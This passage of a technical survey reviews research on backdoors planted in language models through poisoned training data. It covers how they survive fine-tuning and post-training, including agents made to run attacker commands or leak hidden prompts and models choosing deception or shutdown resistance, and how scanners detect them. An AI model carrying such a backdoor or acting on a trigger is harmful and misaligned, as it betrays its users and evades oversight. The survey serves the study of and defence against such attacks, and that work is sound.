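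Fortier and colleagues think the difference comes from how strongly clean data contradicts the planted answer. A recording has one correct transcript, but the same voice can plausibly sound angry or afraid, and the model identified emotions correctly only about two-thirds of the time. Another possible explanation is that the emotion trigger makes a voice resemble a truly angry one, so any connector trained to recognise anger responds to it. The BadEncoder attack works in this way, by making a triggered picture resemble a road sign.

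LoRA also freezes weights, though less obviously. It trains a small correction $BA$ and leaves the original matrix $W_0$ fixed. Because $W_0$ still responds to the trigger in the same way, $BA$ has to cancel that response to remove the backdoor, and training on clean data does little to make it do so. Luong and Chen (2026) report in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that LoRA training on clean data is notably bad at removing backdoors from poisoned language models.

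Luong and Chen found that LoRA fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place because its corrections are weak and poorly directed, rather than because it trains few values, as many people believe. The corrections are far weaker than the original weights, match the clean task poorly, and overlap with the directions in which the model responds to the trigger. A strong enough correction could in theory suppress the backdoor, but ordinary LoRA training rarely produces one.

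### Fine-tuning on an unrelated task

People often use a base model for a task its publisher never considered. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model while training it on programming tasks. The backdoor made the model reveal its operator's hidden instructions when the input passed a certain length. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic.

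The attack success rate fell to about 40 percent, so the model would still often disclose its instructions after being fine-tuned to sort news. Its accuracy on the new task was 91.55 percent, compared with 91.68 percent for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, and no ordinary test would have revealed the difference. However, this is a poor test of what happens when the clean data lacks the trigger, because some articles in the news dataset are long and probably met the trigger condition occasionally, paired with a normal answer.

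Cui and colleagues tracked backdoors in three small models through two rounds of fine-tuning. The backdoors made the models refuse to answer when a trigger appeared in a sentiment task. The first round used clean examples of the same task. The second used programming and mathematics problems, with some clean sentiment examples mixed in. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | How they planted the backdoor | At release | After clean sentiment data | After programming and mathematics |
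|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Poisoned examples | 100 | 70 | Under 30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Edited weights | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Poisoned examples | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Edited weights | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Poisoned examples | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Edited weights | 49 | 53 | 55 |

The backdoors planted with ordinary poisoned examples mostly disappeared, two of them in the first round, but those planted by editing weights hardly weakened in the two larger models. Cui and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the edits change only a few chosen layers, and sentiment training may not change those weights much. The edited backdoors worked only about half to two-thirds of the time to begin with, and in the smallest model the edit lowered accuracy on the sentiment task to 70 percent, which a careful user would notice.

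Li and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and Zhan and colleagues built backdoors to resist fine-tuning, and these survived much better than ordinary ones. Cui and colleagues used theirs to compare ways of running the second round in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics alone reduced the attack success rate to 67 percent and accuracy on the sentiment task to 81 percent. Mixing in clean sentiment examples raised accuracy to 88 percent, but the attack success rate returned to 100 percent. A method that freezes part of the model kept accuracy at 95 percent and the attack success rate at 100 percent, but the model solved only 10 percent of the programming problems instead of 46 percent.

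Developers use both techniques to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills. In this experiment the backdoor was closely tied to the sentiment skill, so protecting the skill also protected the backdoor. This may not be true of an ordinary backdoor, since clean sentiment data alone had removed most of those.

### What favours survival or erasure

The formula most directly implies that fine-tuning can erase a backdoor when the trigger appears in the fine-tuning data. Kurita and colleagues chose rare words as triggers because they expected fine-tuning to overwrite a backdoor attached to a common one. Wen and colleagues, who used text length as the trigger, tested contradictory examples by adding correctly labeled texts that met the length condition. With 100 such texts, the attack's success rate fell to 78 percent for a trigger that required one exact length, but only to 95 percent for a trigger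 that covered every length above a threshold. They added these texts to the original poisoned training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many a later developer would need to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on clean data has much more to correct when a backdoor also acts without its trigger. Two of Zhan and colleagues' experimental models issued the planted command on 87 and 99 percent of ordinary inputs, and both lost the behaviour completely within the first pass through the clean data. Their gradients also conflicted with clean training, so the cause isn't certain, but the result is what we would expect from the toy model when ordinary inputs use the backdoor's weights.

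The learning rate used in fine-tuning can matter as much as the data. Li and colleagues found that both the plain poisoning method and Kurita and colleagues' penalty worked well when the victim used a learning rate of 0.00002, the low end of the usual range for BERT. At 0.00007, the triggers flipped fewer than half the labels. At 0.0001, they flipped 12 and 18 percent for the two methods, compared with 9 percent for an unpoisoned model. At higher rates, the models no longer learned the task properly.

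No single step size is safe for every task. At a step size of 0.00005, Li and colleagues' plain backdoor still flipped 82 percent of labels on one collection of spam emails. On another, it flipped 34 percent when the attacker had the victim's data and 2 percent when the attacker had only substitute data.

Longer fine-tuning generally weakens a backdoor, but not steadily. In Zhan and colleagues' models, the backdoor's success rate went up and down during fine-tuning, and further training on the same data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model without removing it. In one of Cui and colleagues' experiments with a specially chosen trigger, the success rate fell from 100 to 4 percent in the first round, then rose to 17 percent in the second.

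In Kurita and colleagues' experiments, larger steps weakened the backdoor more than extra steps did. Cutting the batch size from 32 to 8 made the victim take four times as many steps over the same data, but the trigger still flipped 99.7 percent of labels. Steps two and a half times the original size cut the rate to 65 percent. The extra steps may have done so little because small steps in varying directions partly cancel out.

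Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including the trigger-only weights that clean training otherwise leaves unchanged. In its usual form, each step multiplies a weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. After $T$ steps, a weight with no other updates shrinks to about $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$ of its original size.

Kurita and colleagues tried a weight decay of 0.00001, and the trigger still flipped every label. This is expected, because three passes over their sentiment data (about 6,300 steps) at a step size of 0.00002 would shrink the trigger's weights by only about 0.0001 percent. A decay a thousand times stronger would shrink them by about 0.1 percent. With that stronger decay, a million steps at BERT's peak pre-training step size would shrink them by almost two-thirds. Weight decay therefore does almost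 nothing in a typical fine-tuning run, though it can matter in a long pre-training run.

An ordinary developer has little reason to choose the conditions that erase a backdoor. LoRA takes fewer computing resources than training every weight, small steps preserve what the base model has learned, and a few passes over the data are usually enough to learn the task. If the shop makes all three choices and its reviews never contain the trigger word, its fine-tuning disturbs the backdoor about as little as fine-tuning can.

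## What survives when a base model is trained into a chatbot or an agent

Unlike the shop's classifier, which needs one short round of fine-tuning, a chatbot or coding agent goes through several longer rounds with different objectives, and a backdoor may fade in any of them. To find out whether it survives, researchers add poisoned data at an early stage, run the later stages on clean data and test the finished model.

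### SFT, DPO and RL

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model to predict the next token in example conversations, usually with the loss computed only on the replies. It teaches the model the format of a conversation and what a good reply looks like.

For direct preference optimization (DPO), let $r(y)$ be how much the log probability of answer $y$ has risen since the end of SFT. The loss for a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt is

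$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(y_{\text{rejected}})\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in probability counts. With $\beta = 0.2$, the loss starts at 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, it falls to 0.56.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them. In a common version, the model tries each task several times, and training makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the average of the other attempts and less likely if it scored below. If one of four attempts scores 1 and the rest score 0, training gives the success a weight of +1 and each failure a weight of −1/3.

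RL can therefore correct only what the model writes during training. If the training tasks never contain the trigger, the model almost never produces the planted output or loses reward for it. Any weakening of the backdoor then has to come from changes to weights it shares with ordinary tasks, as in the gradient argument for fine-tuning.

### Two experiments from 2024

*Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) made this question prominent. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned two kinds of backdoor into a model from Anthropic's Claude family. One made it write code with security holes, and the other made it repeat a hostile phrase. Both survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that wrote out hidden reasoning before they answered.

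According to Zhan and colleagues, the insecure-code backdoor also stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) adds that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models.

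Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pre-training, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Their results are therefore good evidence about models that someone has deliberately altered, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could achieve only by putting text on the web.

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested that attacker directly. They trained models in five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1 percent of the tokens. Each planted behaviour had its own set of models. They then ran clean SFT and DPO on public conversations, which included safe answers to harmful requests.

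| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100 percent of triggered prompts |
| Revealing the prompt | Yes | In all but the smallest model, leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models did |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

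Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as persistent if it differed measurably from an unpoisoned model's, which is a weaker standard than reliable success for an attacker. The gibberish backdoor met both standards. It persisted even when they poisoned only 0.001 percent of the tokens (a million tokens), and it was about as effective at 0.01 percent as at 0.1 percent. They didn't test the other behaviours at these lower rates.

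The trigger meant to bypass safety training often made the models' answers incoherent, but not more harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently, since each was trained on only about 5 percent as much data as the public models they imitated. Another possible reason is that SFT and DPO trained directly against harmful answers, while nothing in the clean data concerned gibberish. Nobody has tested which explanation is right, and leaving out the safety examples would not easily settle it, because a model without safety training has few refusals to bypass.

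### From web text to an agent's commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) was the first study to show that poisoned pre-training text can make a finished agent run an attacker's command. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with 0.1 percent of the data poisoned. They then used clean SFT, DPO and RL to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands.

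They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a feature that occurs naturally in requests from people at a particular organisation, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the model's release. They had the agent answer each of about 1,000 new prompts 32 times and checked whether it wrote the planted command. The table gives percentages after all three stages, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

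| Parameters | Ordinary trigger: any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger: single attempt | Rare trigger: any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 |

The researchers prefer the figure for 32 attempts because a widely used agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is closer to the risk in one encounter. The two figures also show that the success rate varies across prompts. If the backdoor in the largest model had a 50.9 percent chance of working on every attempt, it would almost never fail 32 times in a row, but it did so on 7.3 percent of prompts, so it must rarely work on those.

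The much weaker result for the rare string may not be due to the trigger alone, because the two tests used different tasks. The rare string appeared in a note attached to an unrelated task, such as listing files, and the researchers had excluded tasks that involved installing software. The test of the ordinary trigger used requests to set up a system, where the planted command would be less out of place. Testing both triggers with the same tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of tasks.

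The controls rule out the most obvious alternative explanations. Models pre-trained without poison never wrote the command, even when the trigger was present. After post-training, the poisoned models never wrote it on 300 ordinary terminal tasks. On the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed, they wrote it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. The researchers did not report a test of the ordinary trigger's setup requests with the triggering feature removed, so it is less clear how precisely that backdoor responds to its trigger.

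Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor either. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. After post-training, they chose the right program to run in 67.2 percent of terminal tasks, compared with 64.6 percent for the clean model.

### Why the backdoor appears after SFT

Before post-training, the planted command was rare in most runs. For the largest models and the ordinary trigger, its average rate over 32 attempts was 30.2 percent after pre-training, 92.0 percent after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after RL. The researchers attribute the lower rate before SFT to the base model not having learned the conversation format used in the test. It may have learned from the poisoned text to associate the command with the trigger, but it has not yet learned to answer a request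 with a command. Clean SFT teaches it to do that, and the planted association then affects what it writes.

The base models scored about zero on ordinary terminal tasks in the same format, which supports this explanation. But one of the three largest models wrote the command for 85.0 percent of prompts even before SFT, while the lowest of the three did so for 1.3 percent. The researchers did not test base models in a format familiar from pre-training, which would have checked the explanation more directly. In any case, a developer who tested a new base model in the chat format and saw nothing wrong could not conclude that it was clean.

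DPO probably changed so little because the DPO stage was so small. It took about 220 steps, compared with about 11,000 for SFT, and its peak step size was one-fortieth of SFT's. Its data covered preferences about safe conversation, not terminal commands. RL used only 200 tasks and about 60 steps. Post-training used about 6 percent of the total computing for the largest model, while for Olmo 3 it took 9 of 56 days. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of DPO and RL than a commercial model would be.

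### Lower poison rates

The poison in these runs was about half a million documents. The researchers also tried smaller amounts, with one training run for each. With the rare trigger and the largest model, the agent wrote the planted command within 32 attempts on 0.8 percent of prompts when the poison was 50,000 documents, and on 1.4 percent when it was 2,500. In the 2,500-document run, 0.07 percent of single attempts succeeded, or about one in 1,400. That run's poison rate, 0.0005 percent, was the lowest at which the agent still wrote the command.

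Although 250 documents were enough for gibberish, here they gave a success rate of zero at every model size tried, including the largest model with the ordinary trigger. That combination was the most successful at the full rate, but they didn't test it with any amount between 250 documents and half a million, so the smallest amount of poison that works could be anywhere in that range.

The success rate also depended on which of two kinds of poisoned document the researchers used. The results above are for the more effective kind. With the other kind, the largest model wrote the command for 3.2 percent of prompts containing the ordinary trigger, compared with 92.7 percent for the more effective kind. Researchers may therefore find no backdoor after post-training only because they chose a weak attack.

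### What RL does to a backdoor that is already there

After SFT, the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues tested had success rates of 8, 20 and 7 percent. They then ran a longer stage of RL, with 150 steps on 1,600 programming tasks, and the rates were 7, 20 and 8 percent. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so a one-point change is a difference of one prompt.

In a second test, the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, and the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6 to 12 percent during RL. With so few prompts, the increase could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would recur. They also cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which RL that rewarded completed tasks improved web and customer-service agents but left their backdoors essentially unchanged.

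These results fit the expectation that RL has little effect on behaviour the model doesn't show during training. But the largest model in this study is a poor test case. It solved 33.7 percent of a set of programming problems before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor and 6.7 percent afterwards. RL then lowered its score on these problems from 5.3 to 4.7 percent. A developer would probably reject such a model, and RL that did so little for its ordinary skills was unlikely to change anything else.

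### Clean training that does remove backdoors

Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in several models and then continued training them on clean data. How much the backdoors weakened depended on what that data contained.

| Model and planted behaviour | Later clean training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, switching to German | More general pre-training text | Falls slowly |
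| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answering harmful requests | 100,000 harmless instructions and answers | Near 0 |
| Pythia, switching to German | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Near 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, switching to German | At least 100 German questions with English answers | Below 30 percent |

With more pre-training text, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each equal drop takes several times as many steps as the one before. A backdoor that loses ten points between step 100 and step 1,000 would not lose the next ten until step 10,000. Backdoors that all started near 100 percent faded at different speeds depending on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poison into the data, but the researchers had too few cases to find a rule.

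Training on clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. This soon stopped, but the real trigger still worked. Poison that arrives early in pre-training may therefore be harder to find than poison that arrives late, because someone searching for a backdoor by trying many phrases would get fewer near misses to follow up.

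The German questions stood in for safety training. They taught the models to answer in English even when the user wrote in German. This training suppresses German in general, so the backdoor stops producing it even though the trigger never appears in these examples. This worked on Pythia with LoRA, which usually removes backdoors poorly when the clean data is unrelated to the planted behaviour. However, Souly and colleagues knew what behaviour to train against, and a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor would train against that behaviour only by chance.

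Safety training routinely covers harmful requests, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' safety bypass disappeared. The terminal agents' backdoor still worked, even though their SFT data included more than 67,000 examples about commands and code. A possible explanation is that a developer can't train an agent never to download or install anything, because users need it to do both, whereas a model can be trained never to answer in German. This fits the results, but no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

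Clean DPO can also disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the SFT examples gave a backdoor a success rate above 90 percent. After clean DPO, a scoring model gave similar scores to answers to triggered and ordinary prompts. The experiment used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the same size as one of the terminal agents, whose backdoor DPO left intact. Model size therefore can't explain the different results, but several other differences could, including the planted behaviour and the timing of the poisoning, which happened just before DPO rather than in pre-training.

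### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

The results for terminal agents suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, and the researchers expect models from the leading companies to be at least as vulnerable as their own. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for planted preferences. They trained models of five sizes on text that favoured one brand over another, with 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned, and then ran clean SFT. To measure the preference, they compared the probabilities the model gave to two answers identical except for the brand names. The middle columns of the table show how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model chose the planted brand than a clean model of the same size did.

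| Parameters | Effect before SFT | Effect after SFT | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The poison was about equally effective at every size before SFT, but the larger models kept less of the effect afterward. The pattern is less regular at lower poison rates. At 0.001 percent, the effect after SFT was 1.8 points in the smallest model, 4.2 in the middle one and 2.3 in the largest. Graf and colleagues used only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of brands, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

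Other experiments do not settle the matter.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Parameters | With increasing size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Issuing a command | 0.6–4 billion | Higher success |
| Zhang and colleagues | Revealing the prompt | 0.6–7 billion | Higher success |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish and planted beliefs | 0.6–7 billion | No clear pattern |
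| Graf and colleagues | Preferring a brand | 0.065–1.3 billion | Less remains |
| Zhan and colleagues | Issuing a command | 3–30 billion | No clear pattern |
| Cui and colleagues, poisoned examples | Refusing to answer | 0.5–1.5 billion | Less remains |
| Cui and colleagues, edited weights | Refusing to answer | 0.5–1.5 billion | More remains |

The last two rows show that changing how the behaviour is planted can reverse the trend, even with the same models and behaviour. The contrast was sharpest for another version of training on poisoned examples, where persistence fell from 91 percent in the smaller Qwen model to 4 percent in the larger one.

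Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues measured the share of an effect that survived SFT. The main figure for the terminal agents is the final success rate, which depends on both how well the model learned the backdoor and how much of it survived. The test before SFT is unreliable for these models, so nobody can calculate the share that survived all of post-training. From the end of SFT to the end of RL, the three sizes kept 92, 93 and 101 percent of their success rate with the ordinary trigger. The large difference between sizes was therefore already present when SFT ended, and it could reflect better learning in pre-training, better survival through SFT, or both.

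The behaviours also require different amounts of skill. A small model may keep the link between trigger and command but write the command incorrectly, which the test counts as a failure. Copying a long prompt is easier for a more capable model. Producing gibberish takes no skill, and the test for beliefs compares probabilities, so it can detect a faint preference in a model that could never write a convincing recommendation. This would explain why success rises with model size for commands and leaked prompts but not for gibberish or beliefs. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the probability that small models assign to the planted command, whether or not they manage to write it.

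Graf and colleagues' test may also exaggerate how much SFT removes. They tested each base model in the format of its poisoned text, but used the new chat format after SFT. Some of the preference may have remained in the model without showing up in that format. This doesn't by itself explain why larger models lost more of it. Larger models may adapt more to the same SFT data, since they generally learn more from each example, but Graf and colleagues didn't test that either.

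The two studies also scaled training data differently. Each terminal-agent model was trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of poisoned documents, so the smallest had 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Graf and colleagues used 40 tokens per parameter for every model, and their largest was trained on 20 times as much poisoned data as their smallest.

One of the extra runs with terminal agents shows how uncertain the size trend is. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens that included 50,000 poisoned documents wrote the planted command for 20.8 percent of prompts with the rare trigger. In the main experiment, models of the same size averaged only 4.0 percent, although they had ten times as many poisoned documents and about four times the poison rate. Results probably vary too much between runs for one or three runs to establish a trend.

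The experiments that poisoned pre-training data and tracked the effects through post-training used models with at most 7 billion parameters. The two with the most conflicting results overlap in model size only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Together, these experiments provide little basis for predicting what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger that also goes through much more RL.

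### Helpful influences last too

Text that isn't meant as an attack can also have effects that outlast post-training. *Alignment Pretraining*, from January 2026, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its pre-training text describes AI systems. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model's data included machine-written documents in which an AI faces a difficult decision and acts as its developers would want. These documents made up about 1 percent of the data, ten times the usual share of poisoned data in the poisoning experiments.

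They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people, seeking power or resisting shutdown. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time and the model with the added documents chose it 9 percent of the time. After identical SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose it 34 percent of the time and the other model still 9 percent.

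The post-training used more than two million conversations, but its safety examples mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or offensive content. They had little to do with deception or power-seeking, so this may be another influence that lasted because later training didn't address it. The test is also limited because the researchers trained only one model of each kind, used no RL, and measured choices between two written options, which may not match what an agent would do.

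The good examples still had an influence when they were added only in the last 1 percent of the base model's training. The finished model's misalignment rate was then 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when the examples were present throughout. A developer could therefore train an existing base model on such documents with little extra training.

Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent before post-training, but after post-training that model chose the misaligned action less often than one trained without them. The researchers suggest that a model trained on more examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. They did not test this explanation. In other runs, however, where the bad examples came only near the end of the base model's training, the finished model stayed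 more misaligned.

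## Detecting and removing backdoors

Somebody who knows a backdoor's trigger can confirm that the backdoor exists in minutes by adding the trigger to a few hundred inputs. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to look for other traces of the backdoor, and where they can look depends on what they have access to. A developer who collected the training data can search it. Somebody who downloaded a model, like the shop with its review classifier, can examine the weights and the model's internal activity. A customer of a commercial chatbot can examine only its inputs and outputs.

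### Filtering the training data

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) mentions three kinds of defence that work on training data. Some look for words that behave like triggers, some cluster the examples, and some split the dataset and train several models.

To look for trigger words, the shop would train a classifier on the suspect reviews, then remove each word from each review one at a time and record how much the classifier's score changes. It would list the words that change the score most and count how many reviews containing each one are labeled positive and how many negative. In the earlier example, a contractor added the trigger word to 100 reviews and marked them all positive. If half of all reviews are positive and a word is unrelated to the label, the chance that 100 reviews containing it are all positive is $(1/2)^{100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. Ordinary words such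 as "superb" also appear mostly under one label, so a person has to check the list. The shop can then delete the 100 reviews and train again.

Clustering can also find triggers that aren't single words. The classifier learns to label poisoned reviews positive for a different reason than clean ones, so their vectors tend to lie apart from those of other positive reviews. The developer clusters the vectors for each label and inspects any small, separate cluster. This works only if the classifier has learned the backdoor and the cluster is large enough to notice.

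Splitting the training data can limit the effect of poison without finding it. Suppose the shop divides its 20,000 reviews into 201 parts, trains a classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. The 100 poisoned reviews can reach at most 100 parts, so at least 101 classifiers are trained without any, and if those agree, they decide the vote. But each classifier would have only about 100 reviews, and on film reviews the larger BERT did no better than chance with twice as many.

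These methods suit a labelled fine-tuning set much better than a pre-training corpus. A phrase that is always followed by the same kind of text stands out among 20,000 reviews, but the web is full of such phrases, for example in legal notices. Splitting the corpus would mean pre-training many models. Checking documents one at a time can also miss poison that works only in combination with clean data. Das and colleagues point out that someone who downloads a base model usually doesn't have its corpus.

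### Searching the weights and internal activity

A defender who has the model's weights can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, a program searches for a small addition that makes the classifier give that label to every input. In a picture, the program can follow the gradient, changing each pixel gradually. Text is harder because there is no word halfway between "kettle" and "toaster". PICCOLO, one of the better methods for text, instead adjusts the probability that each word is part of the trigger.

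*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2024) found that PICCOLO's search almost never converges when the backdoor is task-agnostic. The paper's method searches for the output vector that such a backdoor produces rather than the trigger word. It inserts a few artificial word vectors into clean sentences and adjusts them by gradient steps until the base model gives an exceptional output. These vectors don't have to match real words, which makes the search much easier. The defender saves each exceptional output and later compares the model's output for every new input with the saved list. A close match means the input probably contains a trigger.

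In a test on 960 models, half of them backdoored, LMSanitator classified 92.8 percent correctly. It found 239 of the 252 backdoors in a set of 42 models, and 11 of the 12 in two models published by the developers of NeuBA. Filtering inputs with the saved vectors reduced attack success to under 1 percent in most cases. However, Wei and colleagues designed the filter for prompt-tuning, which trains a small set of added vectors and leaves the base model frozen. Full fine-tuning would shift the vectors that the triggers produce, so the saved ones might no longer match.

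*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), presents the most practical published scanner for models that write text. The four-step scanner uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples.

First, the scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models often respond with whole training examples, and these match poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Second, the scanner groups the outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group. Third, it adds each candidate piece $x$ to some ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates a score:

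$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part. A low score is suspicious. The attention part is low when the rest of the prompt attends little to the candidate, because backdoored models tend to process a trigger separately. The entropy part is low when the model puts most of the probability on very few words. For example, the entropy is 1.39 if four words each have a probability of 25 percent, and 0.06 if one word has 99 percent and another has 1 percent. The divergence part is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. In the fourth step, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

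Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that produce insecure code. In the cases it missed, the trigger either didn't emerge from the leaked text or didn't rank in the top ten. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5 percent chance of the same result.

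The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact triggers. The final step is less general than the others because its two tests for changed behaviour match the two behaviours in the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned the backdoors into nearly all the models themselves, so the results don't show whether a backdoor from pre-training would still leak after post-training. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to identify a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

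Triggers based on meaning are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to enthusiasm for a series of novels. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text wouldn't have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

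Other detectors need less computing or rely on different evidence. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes one that tries many candidate words on a model and passes the scores to a small classifier, trained on other models to recognize scores that indicate a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary by applying a formula to the weights, without running the model. The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method failed on eight models trained to evade it. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but another token scored higher overall.

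*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) shows that backdoors in image encoders can stay inactive until somebody fine-tunes the model, so testing before fine-tuning is not enough.

### Spotting unusual words in an input

A defender who can't see the weights can still inspect what goes into the model. ONION, a method from 2020, looks for words that don't fit their surroundings, using a separate language model that the defender trusts. If $P$ is the perplexity that this second model assigns to a text, the suspicion score of word $i$ is

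$$s_i = P(\text{text}) - P(\text{text without word } i).$$

ONION scores each word by how much the text's perplexity falls when that word is removed. If a complaint about a kettle has a perplexity of 400 with an odd word in it and 90 without it, that word scores 310. Removing "kettle" instead makes the sentence stranger and might raise the perplexity to 420, for a score of −20. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

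This also deletes some harmless words, such as misspellings and unusual names. It can't catch a trigger that fits its surroundings, like the company names that Kurita and colleagues used. *Lethe* (2025) lists other triggers of this sort, including a text's topic, its sentence structure, and sets of words that work only in combination and are spread over different parts of a prompt. If a coding agent's trigger is the formatting of a file, there may be no unusual word to delete.

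X-GRAAD, the method that Das and colleagues propose, also checks each input but needs the weights. It is based on a finding by Lyu and others that the trigger draws an unusual amount of attention in backdoored encoders. Let $A_k$ be the attention that token $k$ receives from all tokens, averaged over the model's layers, and let $G_k$ measure how strongly the predicted label's score reacts to small changes in that token's vector. The token's score is

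$$(A_k - \bar{A}) \times \frac{G_k}{\bar{G}},$$

where the bars denote averages over the text. $\bar{A}$ is always 1, because each token has one unit of attention to distribute. If the odd word receives 4 units and has five times the average $G$, its score is 15. A strong honest word with 1.5 units and twice the average $G$ would score 1. When the highest score in a text exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the suspicious word, so that the model no longer recognises it.

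The threshold is usually the score that 95 percent of clean texts stay below, so the method alters about one clean text in 20. False alarms on this scale are common. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 5.2 to 7.6 percent for its detector on clean models. A misspelled word in a review does little harm, but a service that rejected 5 percent of a million daily inputs would turn away 50,000 a day.

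### Six defences against BadPre

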